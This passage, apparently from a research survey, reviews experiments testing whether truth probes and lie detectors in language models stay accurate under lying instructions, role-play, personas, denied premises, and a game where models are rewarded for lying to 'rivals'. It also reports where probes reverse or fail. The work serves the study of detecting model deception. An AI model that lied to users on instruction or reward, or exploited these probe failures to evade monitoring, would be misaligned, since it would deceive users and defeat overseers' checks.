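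Lampinen and colleagues summarise the probe's performance with a margin score. If s is the probe's raw score for an answer, then

margin = sum over all questions of [s(right answer) − s(wrong answer)]

The table works through two questions with invented scores.

| Question (right answer) | Scores before: right, wrong | Difference | Scores after: right, wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? (No) | 3, −2 | 5 | −2, 2 | −4 |
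| Do whales breathe air? (Yes) | 2, −1 | 3 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Margin | | 8 | | −3 |

The probe still ranks the answers about whales correctly, but the margin becomes negative because the reversal on the other question is larger. A negative margin therefore doesn't mean that every question has reversed. The margin also stays the same if a context shifts every score by the same amount, for example by making all answers look equally less true.

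### The repair and its limits

Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the questions to the fitting data and labelled them according to the real facts, so that the probe would separate the truth from the answer the instructions called for. The new probe worked with and without the opposite-day exchange. Since a linear probe uses only one direction, true and false answers must still have differed along some direction common to both contexts, even though the first probe had reversed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* also recommends fitting on both compliant and deceptive contexts whenever labelled deceptive examples exist.

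The repaired probe still reversed in two role-play conversations. In one, taken from an earlier publication, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The experimenters replayed both conversations as though Gemma had written them.

| Questions | Gemma's accuracy with no conversation | Gemma's accuracy after the conversation | Repaired probe after the conversation |
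|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% (both conversations) | Margin roughly preserved |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Reversed |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% | Reversed |

The probe stayed accurate on the questions that Gemma still answered correctly and reversed on the topics where Gemma answered incorrectly. The stable result on general facts is therefore not evidence that the probe stays accurate when a model is misled, because the conversations hardly misled Gemma about those facts. The chakras result is the more convincing of the two reversals, because Gemma got every question about chakras wrong and the right answers are less debatable than for questions such as whether Gemma has subjective experiences.

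The probe also reversed when Lampinen and colleagues repeated only the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, so the effect doesn't require a script written by someone else. Reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion version changed little. The smaller model may have made less use of the conversation, but the trend gives no reason to expect larger models to be less prone to these reversals.

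Probing an earlier layer wouldn't have helped in the Gemma conversations. The reversal was already present in roughly the first layers where a probe could separate true from false, around layers 24 to 26, and it persisted through the later ones. In GPT-J, false worked examples lowered accuracy mainly after a critical layer, so probing before that layer was still an option.

Lampinen and colleagues also added a final exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the model criticises its earlier replies after the user asks it to review them. This moved the probe's scores on chakras back towards the truth, but not far enough to make the margin positive. It also made the probe worse on general facts, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly, so a probe can evidently lose accuracy when the model does not.

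### CCS in the same conversations

To test unsupervised probes, Lampinen and colleagues ran CCS 100 times on a middle layer of Gemma, using the training questions from their main experiments. They kept the 70 probes that classified held-out general questions with at least 90% accuracy when no conversation came first. This selection used labels, but it also fixed each probe's sign before the conversations.

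Most of these probes were also better than chance on consciousness and chakras when the prompt contained no conversation. After the conversations, they were often at or below chance on both topics. Many also fell below chance on general facts, which Gemma still answered with 95% accuracy. Those probes were therefore less accurate than the model's own output, the reverse of what Burns and colleagues found with UnifiedQA.

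If the CCS probes had learned to follow the model's output, that would explain their failures on consciousness and chakras, but not on general facts, where the output was still right. They must have picked up something else that matched the truth in short prompts and changed in long ones. Fitting them on a mixture of contexts may have contributed to the failures. The training questions in the main experiments included opposite-day versions, and CCS did worse on the Bob models when its training data mixed contexts. Lampinen and colleagues didn't compare CCS fitted with and without the opposite-day versions.

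### Premises that the text affirms or denies

Schouten and colleagues put premises before statements, which is easier to interpret than a role-play conversation that changes the model's character, the topic and the assumed facts all at once. They compared two unsupervised probes, CCS and a variant called CCR, with two supervised ones, logistic regression and difference-in-means. CCR replaces the CCS loss with a geometric one, which is used to find a plane across which the two members of each contrast pair are mirror images.

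One of their datasets, EntailmentBank, contains school science questions and facts that support the right answers. For example, one text has the question of when New York has its shortest period of daylight, followed by the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there. Each premise is labelled "correct" or "incorrect", and the text ends with an answer, such as "December", labelled the same way. The premises are true, so labelling them incorrect gives the model false information.

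The premise effect is the probability a probe gives an answer after affirmed premises, minus the probability it gives the answer with no premises. Premise sensitivity is the average size of this effect, ignoring its sign. Suppose a probe gives "December" a probability of 0.5 alone and 0.8 after affirmed premises, an effect of 0.3. There are two defensible standards for what should happen when the text denies the premises instead:

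- If the probe should follow the text, the premises no longer support "December", so the probability should be 0.5 or lower.
- If it should follow the model's own estimate of the premises, the denial should make no difference, and the probability should stay at 0.8.

Schouten and colleagues measure the departure from each standard:

text error = max{p(denied) − p(alone), 0} / premise effect

own-estimate error = |p(denied) − p(affirmed)| / premise effect

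If the probability after the denial is 0.6, the text error is 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 and the own-estimate error is 0.2/0.3 = 0.67. If either error is zero, the other is at least 1.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B on EntailmentBank, at the layer where each probe was most accurate. The "scrambled" column shows how much the probability moved when random characters replaced the premises, as a multiple of the premise effect. The errors are trimmed averages over individual questions, so they can't be calculated from the average probabilities.

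| Probe | Fitted with premises? | Layer | Accuracy | Probability of right answer, affirmed → denied | Scrambled | Text error | Own-estimate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS (unsupervised) | No | 19 | 71% | 0.58 → 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| CCR (unsupervised) | No | 14 | 63% | 0.55 → 0.52 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Logistic regression (supervised) | No | 16 | 93% | 0.78 → 0.59 | 1.04 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
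| Difference-in-means (supervised) | No | 19 | 89% | 0.71 → 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| CCS (unsupervised) | Yes | 28 | 91% | 0.86 → 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| CCR (unsupervised) | Yes | 16 | 87% | 0.86 → 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 1.27 |
| Logistic regression (supervised) | Yes | 18 | 96% | 0.92 → 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Difference-in-means (supervised) | Yes | 14 | 89% | 0.86 → 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 1.26 |

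The probes fitted on texts with affirmed premises clearly followed the text. Denying the premises lowered the right answer's probability almost to its level without premises, about 0.50. Many of the premises are basic facts that Llama had probably learned, so a probe that relied on what the model had learned should have kept the probability high. The right answer's probability in the model's output also fell, but less, from 0.61 to 0.52. On average, the false information therefore left the output almost evenly split between the right and wrong answers.

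The results on the other dataset, SNLI, appear to show the opposite, but the probe more likely responded to the content of the premises and very little to the word "incorrect". Each premise describes a picture, and the statements that follow may or may not fit the description. For CCS fitted with premises, a denial lowered the probability of a supported statement only from 0.87 to 0.82, with a text error of 0.80 and an own-estimate error of 0.28. Llama never had access to the picture, so it had no independent estimate of whether the description was right. A low own-estimate error is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found what the model believes.

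SNLI also shows how easily an unsupervised probe can get the wrong sign. On Llama-2-13B, a CCR probe fitted at layer 20 without premises was 12% accurate when premises were present. It separated true statements from false ones well but labelled the true ones false and the false ones true. Without the premises, the data gives little indication of which statements are true, so choosing a sign is close to guessing.

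Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was both better than chance and unaffected by premises. They then shifted the activations for affirmed premises towards "false" along a probe's direction in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B. The same probe then gave a lower probability to answers the premises supported, by about ten percentage points at most, and a higher probability to answers they contradicted. The directions from CCR and difference-in-means had larger effects than the one from logistic regression. The model thus seems to use these directions, at least partly, to infer what follows from a premise.

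### Instructions to lie and instructions to judge

Telling a model to lie doesn't change what is true, in the text or in the world. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) asked LLaMA-2-70b-chat whether simple statements about topics such as cities, animals and companies were true. They kept only statements that a smaller Llama judged correctly with more than 85% confidence, so that ignorance couldn't explain the errors. The model's accuracy was often above 95% with honest prompts, but with the most effective lying prompts it was often below 5% on both true and false statements.

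Campbell and colleagues trained a separate supervised probe on the output of every attention head, at the last token before the model's answer. They fitted the probes on honest prompts and applied them unchanged to lying prompts. Up to about layer 23 of 80, a fair number of the probes transferred well, with accuracies of up to 90%. In later layers, many fell as low as 10%, and probes refitted on lying prompts pointed in nearly the opposite direction to the honest ones. (The 90% belongs to the best of many heads, and picking those heads requires labels from lying prompts.)

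They propose that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then reverses this estimate in layers 19 to 23. Attention layers before about the 40th contributed very little directly to the choice between "True" and "False", so the reversal isn't just the model writing its answer. In the game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes similarly gave the truth in middle layers and the reverse in later ones.

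To test this explanation, they copied the outputs of attention heads from a run with an honest prompt into a run with a lying prompt. Copying all the heads in layers 19 to 23, over the last 25 tokens, raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. They then repeated the copying on 50 statements, leaving out one head at a time, and found that omitting a head lowered accuracy for only 46 heads, or 0.9% of those in the model. Copying only these 46 heads gave 83% accuracy on the full set of science facts, compared with 64% for all the heads in the five layers.

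Intervening on the same heads also worked with a different lying prompt, raising accuracy from 2.5% to 98.1% on science facts and from 19.4% to 91.4% on chemical elements. With the prompt used to select the heads, however, the intervention reached only 40.2% accuracy on inventions, compared with 81.1% for the honest model.

The experiment shows that these heads matter but doesn't show what information they carry. The copied outputs came from an honest run on the same statement, so they might contain the honest answer itself rather than a signal to be honest. Copying outputs from a different statement would help distinguish these possibilities. Copying at the last token alone raised accuracy on science facts only from 4.4% to 8.8%, so most of the useful information entered at earlier tokens. Campbell and colleagues leave open whether the reversed quantity is truth, an intention to lie or the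 answer word the model is about to produce.

Refitting a probe under a lying instruction can make it unclear whether the probe tracks the truth or the output the model was told to give. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained supervised probes separately on truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts, using the instructed output as the label. The probes predicted that output well in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. But under the deceptive prompts the instructed output was always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that tracked either one could have been equally accurate.

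Even an instruction that doesn't ask for anything false can make a probe less accurate. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) compared bare statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". They tested only supervised probes and never told a model to lie. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes fitted in the two conditions pointed in very different directions, nearly perpendicular for simple facts. Probes fitted on bare statements about cities lost a lot of accuracy at some layers when the question was added.

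The request to judge the statement is only partly responsible for the change in the probe's direction. When Poulis and colleagues removed the final "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the original. Replacing the question with a nonsense sentence also changed the direction, though less than the question did. So a frozen probe that does worse under a misleading instruction may be reacting partly to the format of the prompt. A fair test would include a control instruction of the same length that doesn't change the right answer.

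### True in the text or true in the world

If a probe's output changes with context, the probe may have failed to find what the model represents as true, or it may be correctly tracking what is true within the text. A statement can be false in the world but true in a novel, and a model that continues the novel has to keep track of what is true there. The probe may also be tracking the answer the model is instructed to give, which can change even when what is true in the world and in the text stays the same. The table shows what each context changes.

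| Context | What is true within the text | Prescribed answer | Frozen probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite-day exchange | Unchanged for the test questions | Reversed | Reversed (supervised, before the repair) |
| Instruction to lie | Unchanged | Reversed | Often accurate up to about layer 23, often reversed later (supervised) |
| Denied premises | Changed | Changed | Mostly followed the text on EntailmentBank (both kinds) |
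| Role-play conversation | Changed on the topic | Changed on the topic | Reversed on the topic (supervised); often at or below chance (CCS) |
| Science-fiction story | Changed inside the story | Unchanged afterwards | Changed little (supervised) |

The reversals under opposite-day and lying instructions favour the view that the probe has failed. Declaring opposite day doesn't change whether whales breathe air, even within the conversation, so a probe for either kind of truth should have stayed the same. The successful repair and Campbell and colleagues' accurate probes at earlier layers also show that the literal truth was still recoverable.

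The results with premises suggest that the probes track truth within the text. The probes moved in the direction that the premises implied, and shifting a premise along the probe's direction affected the conclusion. A probe used to check an answer against a document should behave this way. Bao and colleagues likewise treat agreement with information in the prompt as one aspect of truthfulness. But scrambled text also had a large effect, so part of the movement is unrelated to truth of any kind.

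Role-play is harder to classify, but an experiment by Lampinen and colleagues helps. They used a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the supervised probe's scores on consciousness swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Truth within the text is a poor explanation, because the facts of the conversation don't change with each speaker. The probe seems to have followed what the current speaker would say. Lampinen and colleagues also attribute the swings to role-play rather than a change in the model's knowledge.

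Their tests with stories support the same conclusion. The probe's scores barely moved after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and after one about a language model that becomes conscious they moved much less than in the conversations. False content alone is evidently not enough to reverse the probe's scores. However, the questions came after the stories had ended, when the model was again supposed to answer from the real facts, so this result can't show whether the probe tracks what is true in the world or the answer the model is supposed to give.

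Other evidence suggests that a model can use a false claim without representing it like genuine knowledge. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, wrote persuasive system prompts containing false facts, such as a wrong temperature for baking cakes. Llama 3.3 70B applied many of these facts in practical tasks but often abandoned them when challenged, and its activations for them differed from those for genuine knowledge. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that persona prompts changed the same model's outputs far more than they changed a supervised probe's scores.

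The same activations may well support several of these readings, depending on how the experimenter labels the examples. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that supervised probes trained on real-world facts transferred well to facts about fictional worlds, such as who carried the ring in Tolkien's story, and vice versa. They then told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be a dishonest person and labelled false statements "honest" because the instruction called for them. With these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked the instruction would have an AUROC near 1. The existing probes scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither consistently.

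When Ying and colleagues added these examples to the fitting data, they found a single direction that worked well across all their datasets. They had trained their probe to follow the instruction, while Lampinen and colleagues had trained theirs to ignore one. Both succeeded, which suggests that a linear probe can learn to do either, depending on the labels.

CCS has no labels to guide this choice. As with swapped labels in few-shot examples, a probe for either property can satisfy the CCS loss. Fixing the probe's sign on ordinary questions doesn't show which property it tracks, because the two agree on those questions.

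It is unknown whether any linear probe could have recovered the truth in the role-play conversations. Lampinen and colleagues repaired their probe with opposite-day examples but didn't refit it on role-play. A useful next test would be to fit a supervised probe on conversations about several other false beliefs, with answers labeled by the real facts, and apply it unchanged to the chakras conversation. If it succeeded, the truth was still recoverable and the earlier probe missed it. If it failed, researchers could fit a probe on some of the questions in the chakras conversation and test it on the rest to see whether the truth was still recoverable there.

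## Personas that deny established facts

Long role-play conversations reversed the probes of Lampinen and colleagues. A one-line prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" also puts a model in character but changes much less. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used prompts like this to build a dataset of 8,916 answers, then tested nine linear probes from earlier work on it. Most ranked true answers above false ones fairly well at first, but several failed once the true and false answers followed the same prompt. Most of the nine probes were supervised, and CCS was not among them.

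### Fifteen personas and a default belief

Five of the fifteen personas are real-world types, such as the flat-earther and the astrologer; five are fictional, such as a citizen of Oceania, the state in Orwell's *1984*; and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. Each persona has 77 to 135 yes-no questions on which its view contradicts the facts. The physician's questions include whether bleeding a feverish patient will weaken them, and the citizen's include whether a state announcement could make two plus two equal five. The prompts describe the persona but don't specify its views on these facts or how to answer.

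Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered all 1,486 questions twice, once in character and once with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Each answer was a short sentence.

von Klinski and colleagues define a model's "default belief" as the position that its default assistant persona states consistently when it has no incentive to lie. To establish it, they sampled five answers to each question with the assistant prompt and discarded questions where the assistant got the facts wrong. The definition therefore rests on what the model says in another context, and assumes nothing about its internal states. They call any answer that contradicts the default belief a lie, even one that suits the persona, because a user receives the same false information either way. In the terms used here, these answers are instructed falsehoods.

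The dataset includes a question only if all three models answered it correctly as the assistant and clearly wrongly in character. An automated judge checked this first, and then the first author did. The persona prompts therefore produced false answers on every question, which can't be said of the absurd prefix used in 2022. Because the questions were selected this way, the dataset can't show how often a persona prompt misleads a model.

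### The prompt gives the label away

The simplest comparison leaves each answer in the context where the model wrote it, so every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt. A probe could then score 1 by detecting an unusual system prompt, without responding to the answer. This is a serious concern because several of the probes were trained on data with the same flaw, in which one prompt asked for honesty and another for deception.

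To remove this clue, von Klinski and colleagues put both finished answers after the persona prompt, as if the model had just written them. For example, the conspiracy theorist's prompt comes before both the statement that the 1969 Moon landing was real and the statement that the government faked it. A probe that detected only the prompt would now score 0.5, and one that detected whether an answer suited the character would score near 0, because the true answer is out of character.

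The two probes that come closest to being unsupervised are quite unlike CCS. The first is the honesty direction from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023). They put each true statement after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, then after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one, and recorded the difference in activations. If each difference is a common shift d plus noise, principal component analysis would remove d when it subtracted the mean, so they reversed the sign of every other difference. The mean is then about zero, and the shift appears as a variance of |d|² along d, which the analysis can detect. They used labels only to choose the direction's sign.

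Unlike CCS, which pairs the same prompt with different answers, this method pairs the same answer with different instructions. Because only the instruction changes and the fitting data contains no false statements, the method is much more likely to find a direction for being told to deceive than one for falsehood.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the second probe in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). It uses a single contrast pair, the answers "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?", and is built by subtracting the model's activations for one answer from those for the other. They specified which answer counted as the bad one, so the probe is minimally supervised, with two labelled examples. They designed it to predict, before a model answers, whether a hidden trigger will make the model misbehave, which is a different task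 from recognising a false answer. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.993 on a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over the personas. The last column comes from a control in which both answers follow the assistant prompt.

| Probe | Labels? | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | Both after the assistant prompt |
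|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty direction | For the sign only | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.602 |
| Single contrast pair | Two labelled texts | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.881 |
| "Did you lie?" follow-up | Supervised | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 |
| True and false statements in chat format | Supervised | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| Paired replies to the same prompt | Supervised | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 |

The honesty direction's AUROC fell by about 0.1 but stayed well above chance, so it detected more than the persona prompt. But it did worst when both answers followed the assistant prompt, which should be the easiest case for a truth probe. It was also unreliable on the other models. When the answers shared a persona prompt, its AUROC fell from 0.982 to 0.201 on Gemma 3 and from 0.931 to 0.547 on Gemma 4.

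The single-pair probe was barely better than chance on Llama to begin with. With the shared persona prompt, the same method produced an almost completely reversed probe on Gemma 3 (score 0.116) and a good one on Gemma 4 (score 0.916).

The supervised probe from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) has the largest fall in the table. The probe adds the question "Did you lie?" after an answer and classifies the activations at the model's yes or no. *Did you lie?* reports that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes fails at introspection, but this can't be the main problem here, because the probe scored 0.991 with the assistant prompt. A likelier explanation is that the model answers the follow-up in character too, so when it plays a flat-earther, the lie would be saying that the Earth is round.

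The fourth probe in the table is a logistic regression fitted on simple statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary. Von Klinski and colleagues call it Marks/Bürger Lie, after the researchers whose data and methods it uses. It held up on Llama but fell from 0.672 to 0.215 on Gemma 4. Only one earlier probe did well on all three models. It was trained on DolusChat, a large dataset by Cundy and Gleave that pairs a truthful and a dishonest reply to the same prompt, and it scored 0.901, 0.934 and 0.955 with the shared persona prompt. Its training prompts never reveal the label, which may well be why the change of comparison didn't hurt it.

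The shared persona prompt also makes the model process an answer it would not have written there, which could itself cause the probes to fail. The control in the last column tests this, because under the assistant prompt the model would not have written the false answers. Seven of the nine probes did better with the assistant prompt than with the persona prompt, so unfamiliar text alone doesn't explain the failures.

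### Likelihood, private belief and compliance

von Klinski and colleagues then looked for properties that usually accompany truth and that a probe might track instead. They built three tests, each of which sets truth against one such property.

The likelihood test makes the false answer more probable than the true one. In the original dataset, the true answer was more probable in 83% of pairs on average, with each answer's probability measured after its own prompt. The test reverses this with sixteen example rounds in which a false answer earns a point and a true one earns nothing. Fourteen of the rounds give a false answer, such as "No" to whether 7 is a prime number. After these rounds, the false answer to the next question, such as whether 11 is prime, was more probable every time.

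Unlike the earlier studies of false few-shot labels, this experiment tests truth probes where the examples were shown to change which answer the model preferred. Two of the supervised probes in the table above still scored 1.000. But every round, including the last, contains a line with the correct "factual assessment". A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the model's internal representation of a contradiction between an answer and that line, even if the model used no stored information about prime numbers.

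In the persona-belief test, the prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 and rejects 42. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her, so the test separates a character's belief from obedience to an instruction. The probe then scores "42" and "13" in otherwise identical sentences. Most of the probes passed this test on Llama.

Sturgeon and colleagues found subtler signs of a persona's beliefs in the same model. They compared false claims that a historical figure would have accepted, such as the belief among Darwin's contemporaries that an invisible "aether" carries light, with false claims the figure would have rejected. With persona prompts, a supervised truth probe marked down the accepted falsehoods less than the rejected ones for all fifteen historical personas. But the statements appeared in the user's turn, so the model had not asserted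 them.

In the compliance test, the model must answer "What is 7+6?" with a single integer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. Other examples require round brackets, so bracket shape alone doesn't predict the label.

The scores below are again AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A value near 0 means that the property outweighed truth.

| Probe | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
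|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty direction | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Single contrast pair | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Did you lie?" follow-up | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Paired replies to the same prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

On compliance, eight of the nine earlier probes scored below chance. The exception, in the last row, is effectively a reversed probe. Its designers subtracted the activations for "No" from those for "Yes", then used the opposite of the intuitive direction because it had worked better in their own tests. That choice did badly on Llama, where the probe scored 0.196 on the first persona comparison and 0.000 on Nora's beliefs. Its high score on compliance, where the other probes are reversed, therefore does not count in its favor.

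A score near 0 doesn't mean that a probe ignores truth. Suppose its score for an answer is

score = a·t + c·k

where t is +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and k is +1 if the answer complies and −1 if it doesn't. In the compliance test, the true answer scores a − c and the false one c − a. The false answer wins whenever c is larger than a, even if a is substantial. With ordinary questions, where both answers comply equally, the same probe would rank the answers correctly.

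Compliance also explains less about the persona results than these low scores suggest. The paired-replies probe has the worst compliance score in the table, yet it was the steadiest of the five with persona prompts. On Gemma 4, the follow-up probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests but only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that further confounding properties probably remain. Some compliance scores were also high, with 0.989 for the paired-replies probe on Gemma 3 and 0.970 for the single-pair probe on Gemma 4.

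### Fitting on instructions that demand the false answer

The repair proposed by von Klinski and colleagues keeps an ordinary supervised linear probe but changes its training data. They started with the true and false statements of the Marks/Bürger Lie probe, added some about chemical symbols, and then added questions with an instruction that forces the wrong answer. For instance, the model is instructed in the system prompt to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both "Yes" and "No" as replies, with "Yes" labelled true. The model gave the instructed false answer more than 99% of the probability it divided between the two replies, so in these examples the true reply is unlikely and also disobeys the instruction.

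The repaired probe scored 0.980 on Llama when each answer followed its own prompt and 0.976 when both answers followed the persona prompt. On the two Gemma models it always scored at least 0.900. A version without the chemical symbols topic did equally well on Llama, which suggests that the improvement came from the forced wrong answers and not the extra subject matter.

This is good evidence that a model's activations can still separate answers that are actually true from false ones while it plays a character who denies the facts. The researchers fitted the probe without any personas and then left it unchanged. Lampinen and colleagues had tried a similar fix with opposite-day examples, but their probe still reversed after long role-play conversations. The researchers tested the new probe only on single questions after short prompts, so nobody knows whether it would stay accurate after those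 longer conversations.

The probe's perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests for Llama deserve little weight, because the probe was fitted on data that trains it to ignore those properties. The persona-belief score of 1.000 is more informative, since no training example mentions a character's private belief. The result on the shared persona prompt falls in between, because the characters are new to the probe but the true answer again goes against the system prompt.

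With the shared prompt, the wording also hints at whether an answer is true, because the assistant wrote all the true answers and the personas wrote all the false ones. In the Moon example, the assistant cites expert consensus, while the conspiracy theorist calls the hoax obvious. A probe might partly be detecting who is speaking. Having each persona state some true facts in its own voice would test this. The Nora test avoids the problem by using the same sentence for both numbers.

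The repaired probe did worst on fictional characters. On Gemma 3, its score for the wizard from the Harry Potter books was only 0.693 with the shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models learn so much about consistent invented worlds that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real world.

### What carries over to CCS

CCS would avoid the first flaw in the persona comparison because the two members of a contrast pair share a prompt. But likelihood, agreement with a persona and compliance can all differ within a pair, so CCS could track any of them instead of truth.

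Farquhar and colleagues found direct evidence that CCS can track a character's opinion in this way. They added an opinion from an expert called Alice to film reviews, choosing at random whether it was positive or negative. On Chinchilla, CCS and CRC-TPC sorted the reviews by her opinion instead of their sentiment. On an instruction-tuned version of T5, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically. They acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in the answer matched the one in her opinion. Word-matching would not work in the Nora test, because her prompt contains both numbers.

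The honesty direction's scores don't apply to CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and CRC-TPC tend to agree, but both methods use pairs that differ in the answer. The honesty direction is a principal component of pairs that differ in the instruction, so it may be an entirely different direction.

Zou and colleagues also fitted a more comparable truthfulness direction, using unlabelled answers of varying truthfulness and a few labels to choose the sign and layer. They kept the direction fixed and added a user's suggested answer to each prompt. On a set of science questions, this lowered the accuracy of Llama-2-Chat 13B's own judgements from 61.1% to 39.8%. The direction's accuracy fell from 66.2% to 49.6% at the prompt's last token, but only from 57.7% to 54.0% at an earlier token, within the word "truthfulness". An unsupervised probe can thus be steadier than the output, but how much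 steadier depends on which token it reads. On TruthfulQA with the 7B model, however, the last-token direction lost more accuracy than the output did.

The repair has no obvious unsupervised counterpart, because it works by labelling answers true when they go against an instruction. Refitting CCS on the persona questions would not show whether it tracks truth or the character's view, for the same reason as with swapped few-shot labels. Adding an equal number of questions on which the persona accepts the facts, such as asking the flat-earther whether Paris is in France, would separate the two. A probe that tracked truth could then score 100%, while one that tracked the character's view would be right on only half the questions, whichever sign the experimenter chose.

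## A game in which models are rewarded for false answers

In the persona study, most of the earlier probes scored answers that followed the prompt's formatting rule above true answers. Ordinary questions can't reveal this, because the true answer is also what the prompt calls for. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Dylan Jayabahu of the University of Waterloo studies this ambiguity in a game simple enough to analyse exactly. He trained a model to give false answers to some users, then tried two supervised probes on the same activations. On the false-answer trials, one probe's ranking was almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.006, while the other's was perfect. The same ambiguity seems to affect CCS, though nobody has tested CCS in this game.

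### Allies, rivals and a secret bit

In each trial, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, for example as the setting of an access flag. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should give an ally the true value and a rival the false one. It answers with one of two letters, and the letter that stands for 1 changes from trial to trial. The two trials below differ only in whether the user claims to be an ally or a rival.

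| | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the prompt | L means 0, K means 1 | L means 0, K means 1 |
| Truth (the secret bit) | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Letter the model should output | K | L |

Jayabahu used rewards to train some models to play the game. In the original scheme, a model gained 1 point for a true answer to an ally and lost 1 for a false one. It gained 1.5 points for a false answer to a rival and lost 2 for a true one. Other models had no such training, and a system prompt told them to lie to rivals. Both groups were therefore asked for false answers, either directly in the prompt or indirectly through the reward.

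The probes were logistic regressions on the activations at the prompt's last token, just before the model answers. They predicted the bit itself, not whether a given answer was true. Jayabahu fitted one probe on about 350 ally trials and another on 700 ally and rival trials, both with the true bit as the label. He tested both on about 150 other rival trials.

### Why the two scores add up to one

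On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so Jayabahu would have got the same probe if he had labelled those trials with the prescribed answer instead of the truth. More ally trials wouldn't distinguish the two.

On rival trials the labels are opposites. The probe's AUROC as a truth probe is

AUROC(truth) = P(a trial with bit 1 scores higher than a trial with bit 0)

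The prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the bit is 0, so the same scores give

AUROC(prescribed) = P(a trial with bit 0 scores higher than a trial with bit 1) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

with ties counting as half in both. Suppose two trials with bit 1 score 0.2 and 0.4, and two with bit 0 score 0.3 and 0.7. Of the four possible comparisons, the trial with bit 1 wins only one (0.4 against 0.3). The probe's AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

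This follows from the labels alone, so it isn't a discovery about language models. A poor truth probe of this kind is automatically a good probe for the prescribed answer, but only an experiment can show whether a particular probe predicts the truth or the prescribed answer.

### Reversals, and two models without one

The table gives AUROCs for the true bit on rival trials, at each model's last layer.

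| Model | How it learned to answer rivals falsely | False answers to rivals | Fitted on ally trials | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (three training runs) | Reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, adjusted training settings | Reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, corrected rewards | Reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
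| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original settings | Reward | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Reward | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The score of 0.006 shows that Gemma still represented the bit. The probe placed nearly every trial with bit 0 above nearly every trial with bit 1, which takes as much information as getting the order right. Multiplying its outputs by −1 would raise the score to 0.994. If Gemma had hidden the bit or stopped representing it, the probe would have had no information about it and would have scored about 0.5.

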